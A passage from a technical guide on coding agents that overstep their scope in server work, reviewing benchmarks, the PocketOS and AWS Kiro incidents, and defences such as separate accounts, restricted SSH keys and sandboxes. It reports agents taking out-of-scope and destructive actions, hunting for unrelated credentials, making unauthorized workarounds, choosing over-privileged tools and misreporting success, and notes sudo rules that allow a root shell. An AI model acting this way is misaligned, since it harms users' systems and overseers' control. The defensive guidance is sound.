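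The typical effect is probably smaller. The full benchmark has 500 scenarios and also randomly varies the prompt style, the files in the folder and other features. Removing the statement in that benchmark raised GLM-4.6's rate by only 2.6 percentage points. The 76 scenarios were a hand-made pilot, and Qu and colleagues treat the pilot result as an upper bound for sensitive cases. The pilot result was also unstable: with a different random seed, MiniMax-M2.7's rate without the statement was 6.6% instead of 21.1%. A sentence about scope still takes almost no effort to write, so even a small benefit justifies it.

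The choice of harness made a larger difference in the full benchmark:

| Harness | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Codex | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

Sonnet 4.6 took out-of-scope actions in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands, an open-source harness. Qu and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenHands stopping to ask whether to continue. The pauses apparently didn't prevent it from finishing the work. Its completion rate of 74.8% was the highest of the four harnesses, although its figures leave out runs that timed out.

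All these rates are probably somewhat too high. A person checked 50 runs and found that the scoring rules had flagged every real case of overreach, but that about a quarter of the flagged runs were false alarms. All the false alarms came from one type of scenario, which was also among the most common sources of flagged runs.

*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a second test with the same lead author, looks for overreach more aggressively. It describes a program that learns which scenarios an agent handles badly and runs more of them. The program sorts scenarios by the type of overreach and by how the user expresses permission. It estimates how often the agent oversteps in each combination, using a Beta(α, β) distribution that starts with α = β = 1. Each overreach adds one to α, and each clean run adds one to β. Before each round, the program draws a random value from every distribution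 and favours the combinations with the highest draws. It has to run each of the 24 types at least 15 times, which takes up 360 of the 500 runs for each pairing of harness and model. It also adds one or two nudges towards overreach to the prompt or the files.

Out of 10,000 runs, 19.51% contained an out-of-scope action. This shows that such failures are easy to find without an attacker or a malicious request, but it doesn't estimate how often ordinary requests go wrong, because the program searched for failures and encouraged them. In one scenario, the user asked for a database migration that reused the existing configuration. In all four pairings that the paper illustrates, the agent copied the live database's address and password into the migration file instead of referring to the environment variable that held them.

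In this test too, the harness mattered more than the model. It accounted for 56.1% of the variation between pairings of harness and model, the model for 20.8%, and particular combinations of the two for the rest. But the harnesses ranked differently. OpenHands had the lowest rates in the Overeager benchmark, but here its pairing with GLM-5 had the highest rate of all, 57.20%. With MiniMax-M2, OpenHands overstepped about 2.4 times as often as Codex, whereas in the Overeager benchmark Codex overstepped much more often than OpenHands with a later MiniMax model. The tests differ in their models, scenarios and scoring, any of which might explain the reversal. Together they show that the choice of harness matters, but not that OpenHands or any other harness is the safest.

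### Complaints in real sessions

Researchers chose these scenarios because agents might fail them. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary work instead, using the logs of 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories. A language model searched the logs for episodes where a developer corrected the agent or objected to its actions. A second pass removed episodes that the log didn't support, leaving 16,118. Human reviewers judged 93% of a sample to be genuine.

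The study's percentages are shares of these complaint episodes, not of sessions, and an episode can fall into more than one category. In 38.33% of episodes, the agent broke a constraint the developer had stated. In 26.95%, it misread the request, and in 22.58% it misreported its work, for example by claiming a deployment had succeeded when it hadn't. It went beyond the request in 10.20%. The category closest to wrong-target errors, which includes wrong paths and checks run against the wrong target, makes up 2.87%.

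In 90.50% of the episodes, the developer spent extra effort or lost trust in the agent, but no system was harmed. Another 8.44% did damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 episodes, or about one for every 1,900 sessions, did damage that was hard to reverse. In one, an agent published a release without confirmation, and in another, an agent rewrote a project's Git history and deleted uncommitted work. Nine of the 11 affected the project as a whole or something outside it, such as an external service.

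Serious damage could be more common than the study found, because the study counts only problems that a developer noticed and mentioned to the agent. If a session set up a backup job that mistakenly copied db-stage every night, the mistake would not appear in that session's log. The severity ratings are also uncertain, since the model that assigned them agreed with human experts in only 64% of cases.

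Developers were also present to limit the damage. Of the episodes whose outcome appeared in the logs, 91.49% ended with the agent fixing the problem after the developer objected, and 2.99% ended with the agent correcting itself without prompting. Running an agent unattended would remove most of that protection.

Agents working in a terminal, the setting closest to server administration, broke stated constraints in 49.49% of complaint episodes, compared with 32.26% for agents in code editors. When terminal agents damaged something, it was more often an external system (7.82%, compared with 1.60% for editor agents). Terminal agents also tend to get larger and different tasks, so the terminal itself may not be the cause of these differences.

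The low rate of serious damage is compatible with UnderSpecBench's much higher error rates, because only two of the benchmark's 32 wordings fully state both the action and the target, and no user was there to object to the agent's actions. In a real session, a developer can add the missing detail in the next message. Neither study measures how often an ordinary administrative request ends on the wrong host or account, which would be the most useful figure for someone deciding whether to grant access.

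### Why agents act anyway

Missing facts are the best-tested explanation for wrong-target errors. UnderSpecBench changed only the wording of the request, so the vaguer wording must have caused the extra errors. But missing facts explain much less of the overreach. Tang and colleagues traced 15.36% of complaint episodes to an unclear instruction and 36.49% to the agent not following an instruction it had clearly received. The labels are only moderately reliable, since they matched the experts' in 72% of cases, but the gap between the two percentages is wide.

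An experiment with bug reports shows more directly that agents can have the facts and still act. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 reports of bugs that someone had already fixed, so the correct response was to leave the program's code alone. The agents changed it anyway in 35 to 65% of cases, depending on the model and harness.

Gloaguen and colleagues then varied the instructions. When they told Sonnet 4.6 to reproduce the bug before fixing it, the agent recognized in 79.5% of runs that the bug was gone, but it left the code alone in only 65.5%. When they also told it to report if the bug was missing and make no changes, it recognized that the bug was gone in 81.0% of runs and left the code alone in 80.5%. Since recognition barely changed, the 15-point improvement came from telling the agent that doing nothing was acceptable.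 More reasoning hardly helped GPT-5.4 mini, which correctly left the code alone 61.5% of the time at the lowest effort setting and 65.8% at the highest, a difference within the margin of error.

The added instruction also made the models more likely to leave faulty code alone. On 150 bugs that an earlier patch had failed to fix properly, Sonnet 4.6 wrongly made no change in 81.3% of runs with the instruction, up from 70.7% with the bare bug report. For GPT-5.4 mini, the figure rose from 77.3% to 93.6%. An administrator who tells an agent to "change nothing if the backup is already set up" can expect a similar trade-off, and the agent might accept a broken backup job as a working one.

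Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that the bias towards action comes from training, because most training tasks require a change to the code. Tang and colleagues similarly suggest that training rewards working code and finished tasks more than obeying constraints or reporting honestly. This is plausible and would explain why the bias appears in models from several companies, but it remains a conjecture because neither group compared models that differ only in what their training rewarded.

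There is better evidence that training can produce restraint. *CLEAT* (2026) presents a method for training agents to decide when to ask. Its agent asked a question before answering 85.6% of underspecified instructions, the highest rate among the methods compared. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on a family of models released in July, describes training them to avoid overwriting a user's changes. Earlier models had relied on extra instructions to be cautious. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the family, matched its predecessor on a test of finishing a task without overwriting anything it shouldn't. Neither result shows that rewarding completion caused the problem.

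Agents may also guess because asking is awkward. In UnderSpecBench, Codex-5.1-mini ended 31.8% of runs with a question in OpenAI's own harness but only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after describing a plan. Ji and colleagues guess that Codex gives the model a clearer way to ask, such as a dedicated tool, but they didn't test this by adding or removing one.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a related situation. The researchers gave eight models repair tasks and then broke the environment, for instance by making the source folder read-only so that only an administrator could restore access. In 98.6% of the runs that needed outside help, the agent gathered enough evidence to know it needed help, after about 7.5 steps on average. It then made another 38.9 tool calls on average, and 34.0% of runs continued until they hit a limit, usually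 80 steps. Some agents tried to get around the restriction without authorization.

Chen and colleagues repeated the runs with a tool for handing the problem to a person. The share of runs that hit the limit fell from 34.0% to 6.7%, and the share with an unauthorized workaround after the evidence was in fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. Even without the tool, agents could end a run and mark the work as unverified. The tool gave them a specific way to request help, and it came with instructions to use it. The experiment can't separate the effect of the tool from that of the instructions. It also concerns agents that are stuck, and an agent that guesses the wrong server usually isn't stuck.

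The tool didn't help every model. Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small open model, used it in only 19.7% of the runs that needed outside help. In ten runs, nearly all by GPT-5.6 Terra, agents gave up on a fault that would have cleared after a couple of retries. *CONTRA* (2026), a study of clarifying questions in programming, found that methods that let the model decide whether to ask often miss necessary questions.

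The harness's defaults are the remaining explanation. Both overreach benchmarks ran the same models in different harnesses and got very different results, so something in the harness matters. But harnesses differ in their instructions to the model, their tools and their rules for pausing. The benchmarks changed all of these at once, so Qu and colleagues' view that OpenHands' pauses were responsible is a conjecture. It also fits poorly with OpenHands' results in SNARE.

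Chen and colleagues ran a cleaner test by changing only one feature of the harness. They added a monitor that detected signs of a blocked task, such as a refused edit followed by a refused change of permissions. The monitor then reminded the model to review what it could still do and offered a partly completed request for help. With this reminder, Qwen3-Coder-30B asked for help in 42.5% of blocked runs, up from 16.3%, while its success on tasks without a fault stayed about the same. A small change to the harness can therefore alter a model's behaviour without retraining, at least for a model that rarely asks on its own.

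### Newer models

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, the most recent models in these independent tests. Neither model ever hit the step limit when its task was blocked. But Sol attempted an unauthorized workaround in 4.1% of blocked runs when it had no tool for requesting help, and almost never when it had one.

For models released since then, the main evidence comes from the companies that make them. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 was more likely than the less capable GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent in coding tasks, for example by taking actions the user hadn't requested, although both models did so rarely.

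Two months later the trend reversed. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope. When OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its own Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI also found that, in simulated workplaces, Astra was significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that lose data.

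The Codex simulation is closer to everyday work than the benchmarks are, but it compares two models and doesn't show how either would handle a request with a missing target. In September, OpenAI added a caution to the card that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings, partly because the model can sometimes tell when it is being tested. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5's behaviour was better aligned than that of most earlier Claude models, but that it still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions.

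## Giving the agent its own account and narrow credentials

If an agent guesses the wrong server but its credential doesn't work there, the attempt fails with an error and changes nothing. This protection doesn't depend on the model or the wording of the request. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 142 studies on the security of AI-assisted programming and found that most proposed defences rely on the model's judgement instead.

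### Listing what the agent can reach

The first job is to list the credentials that the agent inherits from the user's account. On a typical developer's machine, these commands produce most of the list:

```
ls ~/.ssh                        # SSH key files
ssh-add -l                       # SSH keys already unlocked in memory
grep -i '^host ' ~/.ssh/config   # servers with an alias
ssh db-prod sudo -l              # what the account may run as others there
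aws configure list-profiles      # Amazon cloud accounts
kubectl config get-contexts      # Kubernetes clusters
cut -d: -f1-4 ~/.pgpass          # PostgreSQL logins, without the passwords
bash -c 'compgen -e'             # names of environment variables
find ~ -name '.env*' -type f     # files of project secrets
grep -rliE 'api_?key|token|secret' .   # project files that may hold a token
```

These commands print names and locations, not the secrets themselves. The second one matters because once `ssh-agent` (a helper program unrelated to AI agents) has unlocked a key, the passphrase on the key file doesn't stop an AI agent from using that key.

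Some access doesn't show up in such a search. *Coding Agent Sandboxes Don't Solve Credential Authorization*, a blog post from Permit.io, lists command-line programs that are already logged in, open browser sessions, tokens stored for automated builds, and MCP servers. MCP servers are programs that give an agent extra tools and can act with their own credentials. Permit.io sells authorization software, so it has an interest in making the list long, but users can easily check these items themselves. For example, `gh auth status` shows whether GitHub's command-line program is logged in.

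Hiding a secret in an obscure place offers little protection. A Hacker News user described asking Claude Code to find its own API key. It searched for the characters that such keys start with and found the key under `~/.claude` within a couple of minutes.

The list should also record what each credential allows, which is usually far more than one task needs. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite a security vendor's finding that identities in cloud systems used only 1% of their permissions. In their own example, an agent needs two read-only tools to summarize the open issues in one GitHub repository. A classic GitHub token with the broad `repo` permission gives the agent about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, and lets it use them in every repository the user can access. A fine-grained token could limit it to reading that one repository,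 but the user's next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires write access.

### Writing the grant for one task

A grant is a written statement of what the agent may do for one task. For the nightly backup, it could look like this:

| Field | Grant |
|---|---|
| Host | db-prod |
| Account | `backup` |
| Action | Add one line and change no others |
| Object | The `backup` account's crontab |
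| Duration | Until 18:00 today |
| What remains afterwards | One job, every night at 02:00. The user owns it and reviews it in June |

Writing this down takes a few minutes and supplies details missing from the original request. The user can paste it into the request, which should prevent many wrong guesses, and then choose credentials that allow what it describes and little else.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) also argues that a system should authorize each action separately, based on who delegated it, the operation, its object and arguments, and the time. A valid credential proves only which agent is making the request. Most existing systems can't check all of these details, so in practice the agent's permissions have to be coarser.

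### Credentials that enforce the grant

The most useful change is to run the agent under its own account instead of the user's. This account, here called `agent`, has its own home directory on the laptop and starts with no keys. It can't read the user's SSH key or saved database passwords if those files have the usual permissions, which SSH and PostgreSQL's client enforce by ignoring files that other accounts can read. Nothing enforces this for `.env` files, and many are readable by every account on the machine. A separate account also lets an administrator distinguish the agent's actions from the user's in the server's logs and remove the agent's access without locking the user out. But if the new account receives all the user's rights, only the record-keeping improves.

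Short-lived tokens limit how long a forgotten credential stays dangerous. Amazon's cloud, for example, can issue credentials for a role that expire in 15 minutes to 12 hours. Short-lived tokens do little against a mistake made during the task, since an agent can delete a database in seconds.

Parkinson and colleagues propose making time-limited rights more flexible. Their agent holds a small baseline of rights and can borrow more from a limited budget. Each borrowed right draws on the budget according to its weight, and they suggest weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The amount drawn is also multiplied by 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the fraction of a forbidden combination that the session has already held. One forbidden combination is untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to change things or send them outside. The multiplier is 1.5 when the session has held one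 of the three and 3 when it has held two, and the system refuses the third. This is a design proposal, and how well it would work in practice is an open question.

A read-only role is enough for many tasks, such as finding out why a query is slow. It prevents most accidental changes, but the agent can still read customer data and slow the database down with a heavy query. In PostgreSQL, the restriction has to be in the role's permissions rather than in the `default_transaction_read_only` setting, which the session can switch off.

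Test and production systems should have different credentials, and an agent working on one should not have access to the other's. This is the most direct defence against confusing two servers. It fails if both passwords are in the same file, as they are on the laptop in the backup example.

An administrator can restrict an SSH key to one command, which the server then runs whatever the agent requests. `sudo` rules can let an account run one program as another account, but some harmless-looking rules allow almost anything. If the agent may edit one file as root with `vim`, it can open a root shell from inside `vim`. If it may run `crontab -u backup`, it can run any command as `backup` by scheduling it for the next minute.

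A broker keeps the secret and uses it on the agent's behalf, so the agent never sees it. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, describes one from the hosting company Railway. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent may manage, and no token stays on the user's disk. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong object, so Abdelwahab's claim that the fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong. A broker prevents a mistake only if it also checks the request. `ssh-agent` is a simple broker that never reveals the key but doesn't check requests, so an AI agent can use it to log in to any server that accepts the key.

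Some services also offer deletion protection on the resource itself. Several commenters on Hacker News recommended Amazon's and Google's cloud versions, which require a separate request to turn off the protection before a database can be deleted. Others objected that an agent trying to finish its task would send both requests. This is true if the agent's credential can change the setting, so that permission should belong to a different account.

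### The backup job with a restricted key

Before any of these changes, the agent can reach nine relevant accounts: the user's own on the laptop and four on each of the two servers (the personal account, `backup`, root, and `postgres`, which owns the database's files).

To narrow this, the user runs the harness under the laptop's new `agent` account and creates an SSH key there. An administrator then creates an `agent` account on db-prod and adds the public half of the key to that account's `authorized_keys` file:

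```
restrict,expiry-time="202612071800",command="sudo -n -u backup /usr/local/sbin/add-backup-job" ssh-ed25519 AAAA... agent-backup
```

`restrict` turns off extras such as forwarding connections to other machines. `expiry-time` makes the server reject the key after 18:00 on 7 December 2026, and `command` fixes what a login runs. The key can't simply go to the `backup` account, because on Debian and Ubuntu that account has no usable login shell, and the SSH server needs one even for a fixed command. A `sudo` rule provides the connection between the two accounts:

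```
agent db-prod = (backup) NOPASSWD: /usr/local/sbin/add-backup-job ""
```

The rule contains most of the grant. It applies only on db-prod, even if an administrator copies the same file to every server, and it lets `agent` run one script as `backup`. The empty quotation marks forbid arguments. The script, which the agent can't edit, does the rest:

```
#!/bin/sh
set -eu
job='0 2 * * * /usr/local/bin/backup-db'
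table=$(crontab -l)
if ! printf '%s\n' "$table" | grep -qxF "$job"; then
    printf '%s\n%s\n' "$table" "$job" | crontab -
fi
hostname; crontab -l
```

If `crontab -l` fails, the script stops, so it can't replace the existing jobs with a one-line table. It adds the line only if it's missing, because every login with this key runs the script, including a harmless `ssh db-prod hostname`.

| | Before | After |
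|---|---|---|
| laptop | The user's account | `agent` |
| db-stage | Personal account, `backup`, `postgres`, root | None |
| db-prod | Personal account, `backup`, `postgres`, root | `agent` and `backup`, for one script |
| Host-and-account pairs | 9 | 3 |
| Pairs that accept any command | 9 | 1 |
| Database administrator logins | 2 | 0 |

If the agent now tries to log in to db-stage, the server refuses. The agent can still make one of the earlier mistakes, which is writing a job into its own crontab on the laptop. Adding `agent` to the laptop's `cron.deny` file prevents that.

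The agent doesn't need a database login for this task, but the backup script does. An administrator can create a role for it that exists only on the production database:

```
CREATE ROLE backup_prod LOGIN PASSWORD '...';
GRANT pg_read_all_data TO backup_prod;
```

The second line, which requires PostgreSQL 14 or later, lets the role read every table without giving it the right to change any. If a stray `PGHOST=db-stage` now sends the script to the test server, the login fails and the job reports an error instead of copying the test data.

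However, writing this script takes an administrator longer than adding the line to the crontab, so the restricted key is hardly worth the effort for a single job. It is more useful for actions that an agent repeats, such as restarting a service or deploying a new version. For one-off changes, it is simpler to give the agent a separate account with no production access and have a person run the commands it writes.

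### A scheduled job outlives its credential

The agent's key stops working at 18:00, but the cron job the agent installed keeps running. Cron doesn't record which key or session added a job, and it runs this one every night with the rights of the `backup` account, even if an administrator has since revoked the key and deleted the `agent` account. Revoking a credential doesn't undo changes already made with it, which is why the grant above has a line for what remains afterwards.

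The opposite problem occurs when an agent puts its own temporary token into the job. The job passes a test that afternoon but fails at 02:00 because the token has expired. An expiry date on the `backup_prod` password would make the job fail in the same way some months later. The agent's credential should expire soon, but the job needs its own long-lived credential with as few rights as possible.

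### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the loss of its production database in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging (test) environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume (the storage that holds a database's files) at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway.

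The agent needed a token to do this, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove custom web domains. The agent used it in a single web request to call Railway's `volumeDelete` operation with the volume's ID. Railway's API carried out the request without asking for confirmation, and the production database was gone within nine seconds. The backups that PocketOS could see disappeared too, because Railway kept them with the volume.

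Press accounts differ on several details, but most can be resolved from the two companies' own statements. The deletion happened on Friday, 24 April. Crane wrote on Saturday that it had happened the previous afternoon, one day after an announcement Railway made on 23 April.

Crane wrote that Railway had no way to narrow a token, so each one was "effectively root". According to Abdelwahab, who wrote Railway's response, this token covered the whole account, but Railway also offered tokens for a single workspace, project or environment. Abdelwahab concedes that the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. Crane was therefore wrong that no narrower token existed but right about the lack of warning. Crane's complaint also partly applies to the narrower tokens, because they limit where a token works but apparently not what it can do. A token for managing production domains might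 still have been able to delete the production volume.

PocketOS seems to have recovered all its data. On Saturday it was running on a three-month-old backup, and Crane was helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records and calendars. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026) quotes a post from 27 April in which Crane said that Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has "all their data" back. Railway keeps disaster backups, hidden from users, at another site, but Abdelwahab doesn't say which copy Railway restored.

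The reason the agent chose a production volume is less clear. When Crane asked, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether the two environments shared the volume. A model produces such an explanation after the event, so it is weak evidence of what led to the action. The reason matters for prevention because a token limited to staging would have blocked the deletion of a separate production volume, but perhaps not of a shared one.

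Crane had given the agent written safety rules. A later post by Crane, quoted on Hacker News, says the agent was also in Cursor's plan mode, which Cursor presents as read-only until the user approves. If this is correct, two limits on the agent's behaviour failed in the same session. The same request would have failed if that file had not contained the token, or if the token couldn't delete volumes. Railway has since changed its API so that a deleted volume can be restored for 48 hours, as its dashboard already allowed.

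### The AWS outage and Kiro

In December 2025, Cost Explorer, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) tool that shows customers their cloud spending, had an outage. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that the outage lasted 13 hours and followed changes by Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. According to GeekWire's summary of the report, engineers let Kiro make changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

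Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The outage affected one service in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorization by default, but that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected.

These accounts are compatible. The Financial Times article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, cites employees who said that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. If so, the agent inherited any error in an engineer's role. Amazon's version implies that a correct role would have prevented the outage no matter who made the change, which is probably true. But it doesn't explain why anyone chose to delete a working environment, and Amazon's statement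 neither confirms nor denies that Kiro did. The newspaper's version implies that the agent's choice mattered too, because an engineer with the same excessive permissions might well have chosen a less destructive fix.

Amazon's remedy suggests that it saw more than one problem. It began requiring peer review for production access, so a second person has to approve before an engineer, or an engineer's agent, can reach the live system. According to the Financial Times, the engineers in this case hadn't needed a second person's approval, although they normally would have.

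Evidence of a wider pattern is mixed. The Decoder reports that employees described a second outage involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. In March, Fortune (2026) reported that internal documents had originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that the reference to AI disappeared before staff met to discuss the incidents. Amazon said that only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it.

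### Agents choose broader tools than they need

In both incidents, an agent had more rights than its task required and used them. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens when a narrower option is available. Each of its 544 simulated scenarios gives the agent a task and six tools, any of which can complete the task. Three are standard tools, and three have wider powers or bypass safeguards. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager. It can use the normal personnel system, or write directly to the employee database and skip the usual checks.

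The first call to each standard tool fails with a temporary error, such as a lost connection. The researchers count a choice as over-privileged if the agent picks a tool when a less privileged one that it hasn't yet ruled out would be sufficient. In practice, this means using a powerful tool before trying all three standard ones.

Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The small open model Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Rates were often higher for infrastructure tasks, the group closest to server administration. The infrastructure rate was 46.4% for DeepSeek-v3.2 and 7.1% for Sonnet 4.6. All of these models are old as of December 2026, and the low rates of the stronger ones suggest that newer models do better.

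The agents became less careful after errors. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after one standard tool had failed in 13, and after two had failed in 35. This matters when narrowing an agent's credentials, because a narrow credential produces more errors. The benchmark's errors were temporary faults, not refusals, but the PocketOS agent also searched for another token after a credential problem. Adding a narrow key may therefore achieve little if the agent can still use the old broad ones.

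*FORTIS* (2026), another benchmark, describes three reasons for such choices. Models tend to choose tools that need fewer arguments. When a request involves several objects, they use a tool that covers everything instead of using a narrow tool several times. And if the narrow tool lacks an optional feature, they use a broader one.

General safety training doesn't reliably reduce over-privileged choices. Yang and colleagues tested two small models trained with other researchers' methods to refuse harmful requests. The rate of over-privileged choices fell from 68.8% to 62.5% in one model and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other. Training aimed specifically at these choices worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0%.

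Users can label an agent's tools, even though they can't retrain most models. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same scenarios on eight models and added a short note to each tool's description, such as "administer, cost 9/10". The notes reduced over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, while equally long notes about response times did not reduce them. On most models, though, the agent still used a powerful tool once every standard tool had failed, even though a second try would have worked. Combining the notes with an instruction to use the least privilege worked better, in the best case raising the share of tasks completed without any powerful tool from 18.8% to 51.1%. Nearly half the tasks still weren't completed that way, so Parkinson and colleagues recommend labels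 only as a low-effort addition to enforced limits.

A user might also ask the agent to write its own grant. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (2026) tests this with 120 terminal tasks. For each one, a model reads the task and lists the files it should be able to read, write or execute. According to a summary on PulseAugur, current models often grant too much while leaving out permissions the task needs. The researchers got better results by having the model write a broad policy first and then tighten it. An agent's draft can save time, but a person should review it for excess rights, because a trial on db-stage will reveal only missing permissions, which make the task fail. Unnecessary ones cause no error.

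## Limiting what commands can do on the machine where they run

A narrow credential limits which other systems an agent can act on, but it doesn't protect the machine the agent runs on. The command `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`, which deleted most of a user's Mac, needed no key or password. A sandbox can prevent this kind of damage because the operating system blocks certain operations by the agent's processes, whatever command they run. The same limits help when malicious text in a web page or file redirects an agent.

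Nothing forces the model to follow a written instruction to stay inside the project folder. Permission rules are stronger because the harness checks each command against a list before running it, but it checks only the command's text. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) describes confusion between these layers as the most common cause of losing control of an agent.

Rules that forbid specific commands and paths can miss many ways of reading a file. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) describes an attempt to keep a coding agent from reading some files that the compiler had to read. Over five weeks, the list of forbidden commands and paths grew from 14 rules to 586. Of fifteen ways to read such a file, the permission rules covered three and the sandbox covered nine, including two that both covered. Neither covered the other five. Roy tried only two of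 the fifteen and inferred the rest from documentation and shell behavior, and the counts describe one setup. Ignore files are weaker still. According to documentation that Roy quotes, Cursor can't stop its agent's terminal from reading files listed in `.cursorignore`.

### Files, network and privilege

A sandbox makes each file path writable, read-only or invisible to the command. On Linux, Claude Code and Codex both use bubblewrap, a program that starts the command with a view of the file system in which most directories are read-only. On a Mac, they use Seatbelt, a part of macOS that checks each file operation against a profile. Programs that the command starts inherit the limits, as OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains, so a script can't escape them by calling another script. If the agent may write only to `~/app`, the `rm` command above would empty `~/app` but leave the rest of the home directory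 intact.

On Linux, Claude Code gives a sandboxed command no network connection of its own. Traffic has to go through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each requested host name against an allow-list. Tools such as `curl` and `npm` find the proxy through environment variables. According to Anthropic, plain `ssh` and most database clients ignore those variables, so they can't connect even to a permitted host.

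An allow-list usually limits which servers an agent can reach, but not what it can do on them. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database sent one web request to Railway, and any list that included Railway's API would have allowed that request. Docker's sandbox rules can also match a web request's method and path, so they can allow only part of an API. This is less useful when an API takes every operation at the same path.

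The third limit, on privilege, makes the process run as an ordinary user and stops it from gaining administrator rights. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on the drawbacks of such limits, shows how to do this on Linux. The agent's account has no `sudo` entry, and root has no usable password. A kernel flag called `no_new_privs` prevents any program the agent starts from gaining rights. The researchers also removed programs' setuid marks, which make a program run with its owner's rights instead of the caller's.

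These limits would catch the first two mistakes in the backup example, where the final `crontab -` ran on the laptop. `crontab` saves a schedule by writing to a system directory, and on most systems it needs a setuid or similar permission bit to do so. It fails inside a sandbox with the usual limits, so the laptop's schedule stays unchanged and the agent gets an error instead of a success.

### What the harnesses allow by default

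Defaults differ between products and change often. The table shows the position according to each company's documentation.

| Product and date | Files that commands can change | Files that commands can read | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with its sandbox on, October 2026 | The project, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added | Nearly all, including credential files | No site until someone approves it |
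| Codex, June to September 2026 | The project and temporary folders | Nearly all | Off; Codex asks before using it |
| CodeBuddy Code, August 2026 | The project | Nearly all | Approved sites only |
| Docker Sandboxes, June 2026 | Folders the user shares with the sandbox | The same folders | TCP traffic, as the user's rules allow |

The biggest difference, which the table doesn't show, is that Codex applies its sandbox automatically, whereas Claude Code's is off until the user runs `/sandbox` or changes a setting. Claude Code has no sandbox on native Windows, so the developer who lost 48,218 files could have used one only by running Claude Code inside WSL2, a Linux system within Windows.

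Claude Code's sandbox also covers only shell commands. Anthropic notes that the tools for reading and editing files follow permission rules instead, and that MCP servers and hooks (scripts the harness runs at fixed points) run with the user's full access. The sandbox wouldn't stop the agent from putting the backup job in its own scheduler, because that scheduler isn't a shell command either.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists the `.git` folder as read-only in Codex, so a sandboxed command can't rewrite a project's Git history, though it can still delete uncommitted work. Claude Code protects only the hooks and configuration inside that folder, so its agent can commit without leaving the sandbox, but a sandboxed command can also rewrite the history.

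Older guides to Codex may no longer apply. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI has removed the `--full-auto` option, which many scripts used, and retired the `untrusted` approval policy. OpenAI's newest page, from September, still describes the same basic default, in which Codex works freely inside the project and asks before going beyond it. For its own staff, OpenAI prohibits running Codex without a sandbox and requires approval for unfamiliar sites.

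Reading is the weak point of these defaults. An agent that can read the whole disk can find a credential and use it, as the PocketOS agent did. For Claude Code, the following settings in a project's `.claude/settings.json` close most of that gap. They combine options from Anthropic's *Sandboxing* and its newer documentation:

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
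    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "filesystem": {
      "denyRead": ["~/"],
      "allowRead": ["."]
    }
  }
}
```

The last two lines hide everything in the home directory except the project from shell commands. Programs installed in the home directory stop working until the user adds their paths to `allowRead`. `denyRead` doesn't apply to Claude Code's file-reading tool, so credential files also need a `Read` deny rule in the permission settings.

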